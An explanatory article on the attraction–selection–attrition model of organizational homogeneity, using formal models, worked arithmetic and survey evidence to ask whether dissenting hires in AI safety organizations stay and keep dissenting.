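# Attraction, selection and attrition: does cognitive diversity last once it is hired?

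## What the attraction–selection–attrition model says

The attraction–selection–attrition (ASA) model is a theory in organizational psychology about why the members of an organization become similar. The American psychologist Benjamin Schneider developed it in the early 1980s, and his 1987 article "The People Make the Place" is its best-known version. According to Schneider, people apply to workplaces that suit them, managers choose applicants who fit in with the staff, and employees who turn out to be a poor fit leave.

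The model bears on whether people hired because they think differently from an organization's staff stay, and whether those who stay continue to think differently. Suppose an organization hires ten such people. If seven remain after three years and three of those seven have adopted the majority view, only four of the ten still add what the organization hired them for, although the personnel records list seven. The question matters to AI safety organizations, meaning company teams, nonprofits and public bodies whose stated purpose includes reducing severe risks from advanced AI. Many of their staff join out of commitment to a cause, and much of their work is looking for dangers that other people have overlooked.

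### Schneider's argument

Schneider started from a debate in personality psychology. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that situations explain far more of what people do than stable traits do. Kenneth Bowers replied in 1973 that the experiments behind this view assigned people to situations at random, whereas people outside the laboratory mostly choose theirs. In *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, Schneider (1982) applied this reply to work. He argued that employees choose their workplaces and quit the ones they dislike, so over time they end up among people rather like them, and how they interact makes the workplace what it is.

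The 1987 argument begins with a founder, whose goals for the organization reflect their own character. Those goals determine who finds the organization appealing. For example, a founder who values careful measurement sets up a testing laboratory, and people who enjoy careful measurement apply. Schneider (2020) writes in *People Management in Work Organizations* that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people go into the two occupations.

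The amount of sorting at this stage is uncertain. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) showed students close to graduation two videotaped job interviews, one with a company that rewarded individual achievement and one with a company that rewarded collective effort. The tapes began partway through the interviews so that no particular job came up. Each student then accepted an offer from one of the two companies. Of the fourteen psychological needs the researchers had measured beforehand, only the need for achievement differed between students who chose one company and those who chose the other. A choice between two invented employers is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to think that applicants arrive already sorted.

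Selection comes next. It can narrow the range without any prejudice on the part of the people hiring. Recruiters return to the same universities and use the same tests with the same minimum scores, and Bretz and colleagues remark that organizations often seem to be trying to create sameness in this way. Then comes attrition. A misfit, meaning a member whose beliefs, values or working style differ markedly from those usual in the organization, is likelier to leave than a colleague who blends in. Schneider pointed out that most people who leave do so early, as one would expect if they discover a mismatch soon after arriving. (Newcomers also have fewer friends at work and less seniority to lose, so early exits fit other explanations too.)

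Attrition affects the next round of attraction and selection, because the people who stay shape the organization's reputation among applicants and interview them. Schneider therefore expected an organization's members to become more alike over time, a prediction known as the homogeneity hypothesis.

He also expected this sameness to harm the organization, and the 1987 article used the phrase "dry rot". People with the same outlook tend to watch the same things, so they can miss a change in the outside world that makes the old goals obsolete. As Bretz and colleagues summarize it, the organization becomes less able to respond to threats and opportunities, stagnates and, unless somebody counteracts the sameness, declines and eventually dies.

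This last step has the least support. In *Book review of 'the people make the place'*, which covers a volume in Schneider's honour, Billsberry, Talbot and colleagues (2010) complained that after more than twenty years researchers still had little data on whether sameness helps or harms organizations. Jackson and Chung (2008) report in *The People Make the Place Complicated* that studies link workforce diversity to more conflict, weaker cohesion and higher turnover, but also to more innovation and better strategic decisions. An organization whose people grow more alike could run more smoothly for years and suffer for it only when circumstances change.

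### Founders and top managers

In 1995 Schneider published an update with Harold Goldstein and D. Brent Smith that focused on founders and senior managers. It described an organization's goals as an "operationalization of the personality of the organization's founders", and proposed that founders and senior managers have a lasting influence through the people who join and stay. The three found some indirect support for this influence, and both direct and indirect support for the claim that organizations become relatively homogeneous.

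Giberson (2020) tested the idea about leaders in *Embedding Leader Traits*. The heads of 32 small and mid-sized organizations in the American Midwest, 18 of them founders, filled in questionnaires on five personality traits and ten values. So did 467 employees whose hiring these leaders had influenced. Giberson correlated each leader's profile across the fifteen scales with the average profile of that leader's staff. The correlations averaged 0.48 and were positive in 29 of the 32 organizations.

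That figure probably overstates the support for the theory. Most people rate themselves higher on much the same scales, so even two strangers' profiles would correlate to some degree. Comparing one trait at a time avoids this problem and shows a patchier resemblance. Among the personality traits, only agreeableness correlated between leaders and their staff (0.34). Four of the ten values did too, though two of those correlations fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The leaders also invited the participants themselves, so they could have picked people they got on with. Giberson found little link between leaders' traits and features of the organization such as teams, pay schemes and management layers. Of 165 correlations, 9 were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

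### Not entering, leaving, and changing

An organization can lack people who think differently because such people never join, because they join and leave, or because they stay and change. The model's name covers joining and leaving, but not socialization, the process by which newcomers learn and take on an organization's norms and beliefs. Schneider included it in 1982, when he wrote of "attraction-selection-socialization-attrition" cycles, but the name that became standard omits it.

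The omission makes the evidence harder to interpret. A survey that finds colleagues alike cannot show how they became alike, since research on socialization predicts the same result, as Schneider, Smith and colleagues acknowledge in *Personality and organizations*. The remedies also differ. Advertising jobs more widely may bring in people who would never have applied, but it won't stop a dissenter from resigning after a year. A bonus that persuades her to stay won't keep her dissenting. The ten people in the opening example have already joined, so the threats to their hired diversity, the cognitive diversity that newcomers bring on the day they join, are that people will leave or change.

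People can change to fit a group in two ways that look the same in a meeting. A researcher might join a safety team convinced that publishing the parameters of powerful AI models does more good than harm, while most of her colleagues think the opposite. Two years later she argues their case. If she now believes it, and would say the same to an old friend or in an anonymous survey, she has undergone conversion, a real change of belief towards the majority view. If she has only stopped saying what she thinks, the change is outward conformity. She still holds her original opinion and might share it with a manager who asks in private, but it no longer affects what the team decides.

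She may have been right to convert, since her colleagues may have had better evidence. But newcomers may also convert for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as wanting their colleagues' approval, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which kind of reason changed their minds.

Work can also strengthen the values people bring to it. Schneider cites research by the sociologists Mortimer and Lorence, who found that, over ten years, rewarding jobs reinforced the values that had led people to choose them. An organization could therefore grow more uniform in its convictions without anyone leaving or switching sides on an issue.

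### Cognitive diversity and the language of hiring

Schneider wrote mainly about personality, interests and values. Cognitive diversity instead means differences in people's beliefs, assumptions, knowledge and ways of solving problems, rather than in their age, sex or ethnicity. On a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, one member might expect disaster to come from a model that deceives its makers, while another, a former air-crash investigator, expects it to come from tired staff skipping a check. The two could be the same age and nationality and have nearly identical personality scores. It is an open question whether the ASA cycle acts on these differences as it does on personality. Billsberry and colleagues list among the theory's unsolved problems the question of which kinds of psychological similarity matter.

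Researchers call the measured match between a person's values or traits and those of an organization person–organization fit. Recruiters more often talk of culture fit, a hiring criterion that favours candidates who resemble or suit the present staff. An interviewer at the testing team applies culture fit when she prefers the applicant who has read the same essays on AI risk as the rest of the team and discusses it in the same vocabulary. In his 2020 article, Schneider recommends hiring for fit, telling employers to look for "the best fit, the most qualified, and the most representative" people. The checklist he proposes against bias covers gender, race, sexual orientation, disability and age, so an employer could follow it fully and still hire people who all think alike.

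Culture add is a hiring criterion that favours candidates who bring something the current staff lack, usually provided they share agreed core values. The testing team would be using it if it checked that the crash investigator would report an unwelcome test result to her superiors, then hired her because nobody on the team had ever reconstructed an accident.

Mission alignment means commitment to the organization's purpose. It need not include agreement on facts, forecasts or methods. A candidate who badly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe is fully aligned even if she puts its probability at a tenth of what her interviewers do. Interviewers can easily confuse commitment with agreement. They learn about a candidate's purpose by asking whether she wants to reduce the risk, but if they ask whether she thinks it will arrive within ten years, they get a forecast. A panel that marks candidates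 down for the wrong forecast is selecting for agreement, even if the score sheet calls it mission alignment.

### Uniform organizations in a varied field

A field can be diverse even if the people within each organization are alike. Suppose two AI safety organizations have four researchers each, and every researcher is scored from 0 to 10 on how much they trust technical fixes, rather than regulation, to make AI safe. The variance of these scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the researchers differ. The variance across the whole field equals the average variance within the organizations plus the variance between the organizations' averages.

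| | Organization A | Organization B | Within | Between | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After people sort themselves | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 8, 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| If both keep only the sceptics of technical fixes | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, four researchers have changed employer without anyone changing their views. The field is as varied as before, but each organization has lost four-fifths of its internal variation. Disagreements that colleagues once had with each other now take place between institutions, in published papers or at conferences, and a decision that Organization A makes in private doesn't benefit from them. The third row shows what happens when both organizations hire and lose the same kinds of people and those who don't fit leave the field.

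Real sorting is much milder than in the table. Of the personality traits in Giberson's sample, agreeableness differed most between organizations, with an F ratio of 2.79 (the variation between organizations relative to what chance differences among individuals would produce). With about fifteen employees per organization, this means that roughly 11 percent of the variation in agreeableness was between organizations and the rest was among colleagues. In this literature, "homogeneous" usually means somewhat less varied than a group drawn at random.

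### The objection that situations shape people

Schneider's 1987 article held that "the attributes of people" are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". The main conceptual objection is that this ignores how situations also shape people. Jennifer Chatman, Elaine Wong and Caneel Joyce made a version of this objection in a chapter of the 2008 volume honouring Schneider. According to Billsberry and colleagues, they wanted the theory to return to its roots in the interaction of person and setting, and thought this would reveal more than measuring how well the two match, especially about misfits. Their view is plausible because a dissenter may speak freely under a manager who rewards objections and fall silent under one who resents them, even though her values match the organization's equally badly in both cases.

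Jackson and Chung add that people react to perceived and social differences as well as psychological ones. Suppose business units with a wide mix of personalities are less cohesive. Since people of different temperaments go into different occupations, the cause might be friction between occupations, such as engineers and lawyers competing for budget. A researcher who measured only personality would then wrongly attribute the lower cohesion to personality differences.

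They also describe a 1991 study by Jackson and others of top management teams in American financial firms, which contradicted one detail of the model. Over four years, the more diverse teams lost more members, as the model suggests, but the executives who differed most from their teammates were no more likely to leave than the others. The researchers suspected that diversity had made the whole team uncomfortable, and concluded that sameness within the teams came from selection and promotion rather than from dissimilar members leaving.

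Schneider answered the general objection in 1982, before most of his critics raised it. He accepted that behaviour has both internal and external causes, but denied that the external ones are independent of the people present. He observed that when a police department trains recruits along military lines, many of them have already served in the armed forces. On this view, the pressure a newcomer feels comes largely from earlier rounds of attraction, selection and attrition. The 1995 update conceded that his writings had "studiously ignored" demographic differences and argued that the model's predictions apply to them equally well. By 2008 he was also giving perceptions of fit a founding role in the model. Billsberry and colleagues thought this somewhat weakened the idea of a self-reinforcing cycle, because it made attraction a feeling that people have about an organization and no longer the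 stage at which they apply.

John Wanous and Arnon Reichers offered Schneider some support in the same volume. They examined how business schools' rankings changed after the schools moved into new buildings, some costing more than $120 million. The effect was slightly negative, apart from a one-year rise among people who had known both the old and new buildings. But a building is a poor proxy for the situation Chatman and her co-authors had in mind, which consists mostly of other people and what they reward.

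Schneider's reply is persuasive about where workplace norms come from, but it helps less with the ten new hires, who had no part in making the norms they meet on their first day. If a recruit shares the mission but disputes the majority's forecast, that disagreement may also count against them more than an outsider's would. Jackson and Chung cite a laboratory study by Chen and Kenrick in which people reacted more strongly to undesirable attributes in members of their own group than in outsiders.

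## Formal models of how a workforce becomes alike

Schneider set out his theory in words, which leaves open how much each part of the cycle matters. An organization might lose most of its variety through resignations, through employees changing their minds, or through its choices about whom to hire. Economists and organization theorists have since modeled the process with equations and computer simulations, in which they can change one assumption and see the effect.

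### A worked example

Suppose an organization has a constant staff of 100. Most of them share a view on some important question, and the rest, the dissenters, reject it. Of every ten people the organization hires, three are dissenters. Each year 20 percent of the dissenters and 10 percent of the others leave. Then 10 percent of the remaining dissenters convert to the majority view, and finally the organization fills its vacancies. (This is original arithmetic with hypothetical rates. The numbers come from no study.)

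Let D be the number of dissenters at the start of a year. After the departures 0.8D of them remain, and after the conversions 0.72D. The vacancies number 0.2D + 0.1(100 − D), or 10 + 0.1D. Three-tenths of the replacements are dissenters, which adds 3 + 0.03D. Next year's number is therefore

D′ = 0.72D + 3 + 0.03D = 0.75D + 3

The number of dissenters stops changing when D = 0.75D + 3, which gives D = 12. In an average year at that level, 2.4 dissenters leave, about one converts and 3.4 arrive. Dissenters make up 12 percent of the staff, even though they are still 30 percent of each year's hires.

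The number of dissenters falls toward 12 fairly quickly, with the gap shrinking by a quarter each year. An organization that starts with 30 dissenters has about 25 after one year, 20 after three and 16 after five. Of ten dissenters who join on the same day, between five and six still work there three years later, and fewer than four of those still dissent.

Changing the assumptions one or two at a time gives the following long-run shares.

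| Assumptions | Dissenters as a share of staff |
|---|---|
| Everyone leaves at the same rate, nobody converts | 30% |
| Dissenters leave twice as often as others, nobody converts | 17.6% |
| Everyone leaves at 10% a year, 10% of dissenters convert | 15.8% |
| Dissenters leave twice as often and 10% convert (the original example) | 12% |
| The original example, but dissenters also pass selection half as often | 6.7% |
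| The original example, but the staff doubles every year | 26.4% |

In the row on selection, 30 percent of suitable applicants are dissenters, but interviewers pass them half as often as they pass others. For every 70 hires from the majority there are then 15 dissenters instead of 30, so 17.6 percent of hires dissent. The figure is the same in the row where dissenters differ only in leaving twice as often. When hires balance departures, the number of people of a given kind equals the number who arrive each year multiplied by the years they typically stay, so halving the arrivals reduces that number as much as halving the stay.

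Hiring more dissenters is a weak remedy on its own. If dissenters made up half of all hires instead of three-tenths, their share of the staff would rise from 12 percent to only about 22 percent. To keep 30 dissenters among its 100 employees, the organization would have to fill nearly two-thirds of its openings with dissenters.

Rapid growth hides the loss of dissenters. When the staff doubles every year and the organization also replaces everyone who leaves, more than half the staff have been there for less than a year, and few of them have had time to quit or change their minds. Each dissenter is still as likely to leave or convert as without growth, but a survey would find 26 percent dissenting, close to the 30 percent among new hires, and managers might conclude that they are good at keeping dissenters. Once growth stops, the share of dissenters falls to 23 percent within a year and 18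 percent within three, and it eventually approaches 12 percent.

The difference between 30 and 12 percent matters most in small groups. If the organization draws a team of ten at random from a staff with 30 dissenters, the team has no dissenter about 2 percent of the time. With 12 dissenters, that happens about a quarter of the time.

The example sorts people into two camps on one question, whereas most employees side with the majority on some questions and against it on others. It still counts dissenters who have stopped speaking up. It also keeps the rates of leaving and converting fixed. The people readiest to leave or convert would do so early, and those who remained would be more stubborn, so rates measured among newcomers would exaggerate the long-run loss. But dissenters may become more likely to leave as their numbers fall, which would make the loss worse.

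The example leaves out two other things that have large effects. First, it has nobody in the majority coming round to the dissenters' view. If 2 percent of the majority did so each year, the dissenting share would settle at about 18 percent instead of 12, because even a small fraction of the much larger majority is many people. Second, it lacks the feedback in Schneider's theory, in which the present staff influence who joins next. If the share of dissenters among new hires were halfway between 30 percent and their share of the current staff, dissenters would end up as 7 percent of the staff.

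### Why managers hire people who agree with them

An interviewer may turn dissenters away without disliking them. In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, the economist Van den Steen (2010) derived the preference for like-minded hires solely from a wish to see the work succeed.

Economists usually assume that people start from the same beliefs, called priors, and differ later only because they have seen different information. On that assumption, a manager should treat a capable colleague's disagreement as evidence that she may be wrong. Van den Steen assumes instead that people can have different priors, so two people may know the same facts, know that they disagree, and go on disagreeing. This seems realistic for questions with little data.

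Suppose, again hypothetically, that a manager needs someone to choose between two methods, A and B, and to work without supervision. Only one method will succeed, and she is 80 percent confident that it is A. Each candidate will use the method he believes in, so she gives a candidate who believes in A an 80 percent chance of success and an equally able candidate who believes in B a 20 percent chance. If success is worth $100,000, she should be willing to pay up to $60,000 more for the candidate who agrees with her. Van den Steen (2005) wrote in the working-paper version that people prefer colleagues with the same beliefs because such colleagues "will do the right thing".

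Applicants can reason the same way. Someone who believes in B expects a company committed to A to fail, and would rather work where people use B. Van den Steen calls this self-sorting. It produces what Schneider called attraction and selection, although nobody in the model prefers similar people or feels uncomfortable around different ones.

People can also come to agree after they join, because the manager decides what the company tries and everyone sees the results. Suppose the manager is 80 percent confident that a method is sound and a new employee is 40 percent confident. A sound method would produce a good result nine times in ten, and an unsound one three times in ten. After one good result, Bayes' rule raises the manager's confidence to 92 percent and the employee's to 67 percent. After a second, they rise to 97 and 86 percent, and the gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to about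 12. The employee has changed their mind for good reasons, without any pressure to conform. But the company has learned only about the method its manager chose, so its staff may agree about that method while knowing little about the alternatives.

Van den Steen predicts from this that beliefs will be most alike in companies whose employees make important decisions, since a wrong choice there does more harm, and in companies whose managers have strong beliefs. In the example above, a manager only 55 percent confident in A would pay a premium of $10,000 for agreement, not $60,000. Beliefs should also be more alike in older companies, where people have shared more experience, and in successful ones. The last prediction complicates the common claim that a strong culture makes companies succeed, because success may have produced the agreement.

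The 2005 version adds that beliefs will be more alike among a company's more important employees than among the rest, and that managers will be choosier about early hires because those hires have lasting effects. If so, founders who want people who think differently will find it hardest to appoint them early on and to senior posts, where a different opinion could change the most.

Van den Steen also concludes that, from an outsider's point of view, companies tend to invest too much in shared beliefs. An outsider who considers A and B equally likely to work gives both candidates in the example a 50 percent chance, so in her view the extra $60,000 does not improve the odds of success. She may still value agreement, since people who agree work together more easily. But the manager is also paying for the assurance that the employee will choose A, which is a benefit only if the manager is right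 about A.

The outsider could be mistaken. A manager may be confident because she has spent ten years on the problem, in which case her insistence on like-minded staff may serve the company well. The argument is stronger for a whole industry in which managers trust incompatible methods and each hires people who share her confidence, since the managers cannot all be right. In this account, a uniform culture can be a by-product of each manager's efforts to get good decisions, even if none of them intends to build one.

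### What agreement buys

Some agreement is useful. Van den Steen's *Culture Clash* (2010), an article about mergers, models how shared beliefs affect a company. In the model, managers who share their employees' beliefs delegate more and monitor less. Employees are more satisfied and put more effort into carrying out decisions. Coordination is faster, and people communicate more and spend less time lobbying for their own preferences. But the company also experiments less and collects less information.

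The benefits and drawbacks of like-mindedness have the same origin. A manager can leave a like-minded employee alone because she expects him to do what she would have done. For the same reason, neither of them sees much point in testing method B. Disagreement can motivate people to gather evidence. An employee who is sure that B works has reason to run a test that would prove him right if his manager doubts it, but he could skip the test if she already agreed.

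The time a like-minded team saves is also easier to notice than what it loses. A research director who hires a dissenter will soon notice that meetings run longer and that she has more drafts to read before they go out. But she will probably never learn which experiments a more agreeable team would have left undone.

Commitment to a purpose can bring similar savings even when workers disagree about methods. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak showed how in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). They had in mind schools, hospitals, charities and public agencies, where many workers care about the result as well as the pay.

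In their model, a worker chooses a level of effort, e, which is also the probability that her project succeeds. Effort costs her e²/2. If the project succeeds, she receives a bonus, b, and satisfaction worth θ, which is larger if she believes in the employer's mission. Her best choice is e = b + θ. If success is worth π to the employer, it gains most, in the simplest case, by setting the bonus at (π − θ)/2. With π at 0.8, a worker indifferent to the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and puts in effort of 0.4. A worker who values success at 0.4 gets half that bonus, 0.2, and puts in 50% more effort, 0.6.

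Employers and workers with the same mission therefore have reason to find each other, and competition in the labour market tends to pair them up. But Besley and Ghatak also saw that this matching can entrench conservatism. A charity director who wants to change the mission must do it with employees who accepted lower bonuses for the sake of the old one. They may work less hard for the new mission, and because she knows this, she may keep the old one.

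These equations don't require workers to agree about facts or methods, so two AI safety researchers with opposite forecasts could both accept modest pay and work hard. But the satisfaction depends on success, and a researcher who thinks her team's method is bound to fail expects little satisfaction. Van den Steen's argument applies to her even though she fully shares the organization's mission. An organization can save on bonuses by hiring for mission alignment alone, but it will be tempted to hire for agreement as well, to reduce supervision and argument.

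### What an organization learns from slow learners

Van den Steen and Besley and Ghatak mostly describe what agreement does for the people in charge. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated the effect of agreement on what an organization knows. His simulated world consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Fifty people each start with a random belief about every fact (1, −1, or 0 for no opinion). The organizational code, the beliefs embodied in an organization's rules, procedures and norms, starts at 0 on every fact.

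Nobody observes the facts directly, and members' beliefs and the code influence each other. In each period, a member who differs from the code on a point adopts the code's belief with a certain probability, which represents how fast the organization socializes its members. The code in turn moves towards the majority belief among members who are right about more of the 30 facts than it is, and a larger majority makes the change more likely. At a middling learning rate of 0.5, if the members of this better-informed group who disagree with the code outnumber the rest by three, the chance that the code stays the same on that point is one in eight.

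If membership is fixed, the simulation always ends with all fifty people and the code holding the same belief about every fact. Some of these beliefs may be false, and nobody can then correct them because nobody disagrees with them.

The beliefs that members come to share are more accurate when socialization is slow. If members adopt the code's view on a disputed point with probability 0.9 per period, only 1 percent of the original disagreement survives two periods. If the probability is 0.1, about 35 percent survives ten periods, which leaves time for the holdouts' correct beliefs to enter the code. In March's results, by far the most accurate organizations were those in which the code adapted quickly to members' beliefs while members adopted the code's beliefs slowly.

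March then mixed fast and slow learners. A mixed group ended up knowing more than one whose members all learned at the mixed group's average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the gain, but the fast learners were better informed during the process because they quickly adopted each improvement in the code. A member therefore does best by conforming quickly and letting others dissent. If people choose how readily to conform, the organization will probably have too few slow learners.

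This gives a different reason to worry about the conversions in the worked example. Each convert may be acting sensibly, since the code is on average more accurate than she is, but the organization loses someone it could have learned from.

March generously assumes that the code learns only from members who are better informed than it is. A real organization has to work out who those members are, and it may well mistake agreement with its existing beliefs for good judgment. If it does, keeping dissenters on the staff would not be enough to correct its errors.

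He next added turnover. In each period, every member had the same chance of leaving, and a newcomer with random beliefs replaced anyone who left. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. But where socialization was fast, a moderate amount of turnover made the code more accurate. Veterans knew more, but the code already contained most of what they knew, whereas a newcomer was occasionally right about something that was wrong in the code. Where socialization was slow, turnover did harm, because people left before they had learned much and the organization already had enough disagreement.

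Turnover mattered most when the facts changed. March gave each fact a 2 percent chance of flipping in every period and ran the simulation for about a hundred periods. Without turnover, the code became fairly accurate, then steadily less so, until it did no better than guessing. Its members had come to agree on beliefs that were now out of date. This resembles the decay Schneider had predicted four years earlier. When a tenth of the members left in each period, the code remained moderately accurate throughout.

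Brahm and Poblete (2024), in *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance*, dispute the idea that an organization must give up shared beliefs to adapt. Everyone in their model has the same beliefs from the start. Members choose between working out for themselves what suits present conditions, which takes more effort, and copying a colleague, which is easier but may leave them with an outdated method. They can't be sure whether conditions have changed, because they see only an ambiguous signal, such as a fall in sales.

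Suppose that a method suited to present conditions is worth 1, that working it out takes effort worth 0.5 and copying takes effort worth 0.1, and that 80 percent of colleagues have a method that suited conditions until now. Copying then yields an average of 0.7 if conditions have not changed and loses 0.1 if they have, while working out a method yields 0.5 either way. A member should therefore copy unless she thinks the chance of a change is above 25 percent. More accurate shared beliefs help members read the signal that conditions have changed, so they innovate at the right moment more often. Brahm and Poblete conclude that this accuracy can make up for the loss of diversity.

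That is a fair correction to the view that agreement always blinds people. A team of doctors who share a sound understanding of infection will spot a new outbreak sooner than a team with many different theories. But Brahm and Poblete take the accuracy of the shared beliefs as given and don't explain how an organization would achieve it. In March's simulation, accuracy comes from members who disagree. The correction is strongest in fields where people can check their beliefs, and weaker where an organization may wait years to find out whether it was right, as with forecasts of unprecedented events.

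### How a culture outlives its members

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, who have modelled organizational culture since 1991, ask how it persists while the people who hold it come and go, whereas March asked whether an organization's beliefs were true. Their formal model in *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021) consists of hiring, socialization and turnover. In it, managers promote the culture they want, and colleagues influence one another.

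The model does not include what a culture consists of. Carroll gave part of the reason to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006), when he and Harrison were studying mergers. He said people could justify any merger by arguing either that the two cultures were similar or that they were different and would complement each other. Counting who enters and leaves left less room for such arguments.

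A calculation much simpler than theirs shows how a culture can last. Each employee has a score from 0 to 100 for how fully they have adopted the culture that management wants. Newcomers start at 40. Each year a fifth of the staff leave at random, newcomers replace them, and then everyone's score moves half of the remaining distance to 100. The average settles at 90. If two-fifths of the staff leave each year, it settles at 83, even though fewer than one in a hundred of the original employees would remain after ten years.

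Newcomers also learn a culture from their colleagues. In Carroll and Harrison's simulation in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, every member influences every other to some degree, and the influence between two people changes with how similar they are. In such a network, someone who joins an established staff learns the culture from everyone at once, including people who arrived only a year or two earlier and learned it the same way.

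A dissenter may therefore outlast everyone who disagreed with her when she joined, only to find that their replacements, whom they had interviewed and trained, disagree with her too. Brahm and Poblete point out that the model does not link culture to performance, so it cannot be used to judge whether this is good or bad for the organization.

### Whether turnover replenishes dissent

These models seem to contradict one another about turnover. Departures make a workforce more uniform in Schneider's theory but keep it varied in March's simulation. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of that simulation, likewise found that low levels of turnover are beneficial and reduce the harm from heavy socialization. But Van den Steen shows that a culture of shared beliefs can persist despite turnover, while Harrison and Carroll find that entry and exit are central to shaping a culture.

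Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about who leaves. In March's model, members leave at random, so a conformist is as likely to go as a dissenter, while in Schneider's account those who leave are mostly misfits. The worked example can represent both cases by changing only the exit rates. Throughout the table, 30 percent of hires are dissenters, and 10 percent of the remaining dissenters convert each year.

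| Majority members who leave each year | Dissenters who leave each year | Dissenters as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 40% | 8.1% |

When everyone is equally likely to leave, higher turnover means more dissent, as March found, because new dissenters replace people who have converted. This is still true when dissenters leave twice as often as others, if both rates rise together. Doubling the rates from 20 to 40 percent for dissenters and from 10 to 20 percent for everyone else raises dissenters' share of the workforce from 12 to 15 percent. The share falls when only dissenters leave more often, as in the last row. A low overall resignation rate therefore does not prove that an organization is keeping its variety of views, since the staff may have been together long enough to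 agree.

The models also make different assumptions about new hires. March's recruits have random beliefs, and he warned that turnover would be a much poorer source of new ideas if an organization replaced leavers with people closer to its code. Van den Steen's managers hire such people. In the worked example, if new hires dissented only as often as existing staff, conversion would gradually reduce the dissenting share to zero, whatever the rate of turnover. March's case for turnover therefore depends on a kind of hiring that managers, by Van den Steen's reasoning, have good reason to avoid.

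March also noticed a conflict of interest. In a changing world, a person is better off with a secure job in an organization where others come and go, because they keep their own experience and benefit from newcomers' ideas. He expected people to seek tenure for themselves while restricting it for others. An organization that followed their wishes might end up with a permanent core who agree with each other and a succession of short-term staff who don't, so dissent would come from the people least able to act on it.

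Exit and conversion rates in real organizations have to be measured, and one useful comparison is between the share of dissenters among people who join and the share among people who leave. If the size and composition of the staff are stable and nobody changes their mind, the two shares must be equal over several years, because otherwise the number of dissenters would rise or fall. In the original example, where some people do convert, dissenters are 30 percent of those who join but only 21 percent of those who leave. The 9-point gap consists of people who arrived as dissenters and left as members of the majority. An organization could look for such a gap by asking people the same questions in their first and last weeks, although someone who needs a reference may not answer frankly.

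## Surveys comparing people within and between organizations

Tracking who joins, who leaves and who changes their mind takes years, so most researchers have used a quicker method. They survey people in many organizations once, then calculate how much of the variation in scores is between organizations and how much is within them. If people sort themselves by temperament, colleagues should resemble one another more than they resemble people in other organizations.

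### What the share between organizations means

When only a small share of the variance lies between organizations, colleagues differ from one another almost as much as people in the whole sample do. If that share is 10 percent, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) among colleagues is still 95 percent of that of the whole sample.

The share of variance that lies between firms can rise without colleagues growing more alike. Suppose two firms each employ three people who score 40, 50 and 60 for extraversion. Years later, the first firm's staff score 50, 60 and 70, and the second's score 30, 40 and 50. The share between firms has risen from 0 to 60 percent, but people within each firm differ as much as before.

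The method also misses uniformity when every organization favours the same kind of person, since the share between them is then close to zero.

### Managers in America and Europe

In 1998 Schneider and colleagues published the best-known survey of this kind, covering about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations. The managers had taken the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that places people on four scales: extraversion–introversion, sensing–intuition (how they take in information), thinking–feeling (whether they judge by logic or by personal and social values) and judging–perceiving (roughly, whether they prefer to settle matters or keep them open). Billsberry (2004) notes in *ASA Theory* that most were middle-aged white men attending a leadership course.

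In the 1998 survey of 13,000 managers, personalities differed between organizations by more than chance would explain, including between organizations in the same industry. But in a sample that large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more. According to a later replication, *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, the organization accounted for 24 percent of the variance in scores, or 16 percent after controlling for industry. The replication also says the 1998 survey concluded that managers vary more between organizations than within them. That cannot be right, because the other 76 percent of the variance was within organizations.

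Even 24 percent probably overstates the sorting on any one trait, because it combines differences on all four scales. If Schneider and colleagues used the usual formula (one minus the statistic Wilks' lambda), 24 percent corresponds to about 7 percent on each of four unrelated scales, since 0.934 to the fourth power is 0.76. With so many organizations, chance alone would produce about one of those seven percentage points.

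The replication found even smaller differences between organizations. It covered 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 European countries, who took the questionnaire before a leadership programme. The researchers estimated the effects of organization, country and industry at the same time. Organization explained 0.3 percent of the variance in extraversion–introversion and about 4 percent in sensing–intuition. For the other two scales, the figure was between these two or about level with sensing–intuition. After allowing for all three groupings, between 93 and 97 percent of the variance on each scale was among individuals.

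The same study is better known for a different result, that agreement within organizations was only "10–39%". This is the percentage of organizations in which managers' scores were significantly close together, which varied by scale, and not a measure of how much the managers agreed. The researchers used two indices of agreement, which gave similar results. One of them, rWG, compares the variance in a group with the variance expected if scores were spread evenly over the whole scale. It is 1 when everyone scores the same and 0 when scores are as scattered as an even spread.

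| Scale | Average rWG within organizations | Average rWG within countries | rWG for all 2,745 managers | Organizations with significant agreement | Countries with significant agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–introversion | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 11% | 56% |
| Sensing–intuition | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 34% | 68% |
| Thinking–feeling | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 41% | 76% |
| Judging–perceiving | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 13% | 60% |

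The column for all managers was calculated for this report from the published standard deviations, using 300 as the variance of an even spread of scores from −30 to +30. Managers from 165 different employers agree almost as much as managers who share an employer, and agreement differs by only 0.05 to 0.07 on each scale.

The researchers concluded that managers agree more within countries than within organizations, but average agreement is nearly the same in both. The percentages differ because the same degree of agreement is easier to detect in a larger group, and countries supplied an average of 92 managers while organizations supplied 17. About half the organizations supplied fewer than five, too few for a reliable test. The low percentages are therefore weak evidence against the homogeneity hypothesis. The small share of variance between organizations is much better evidence that any sorting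 is slight.

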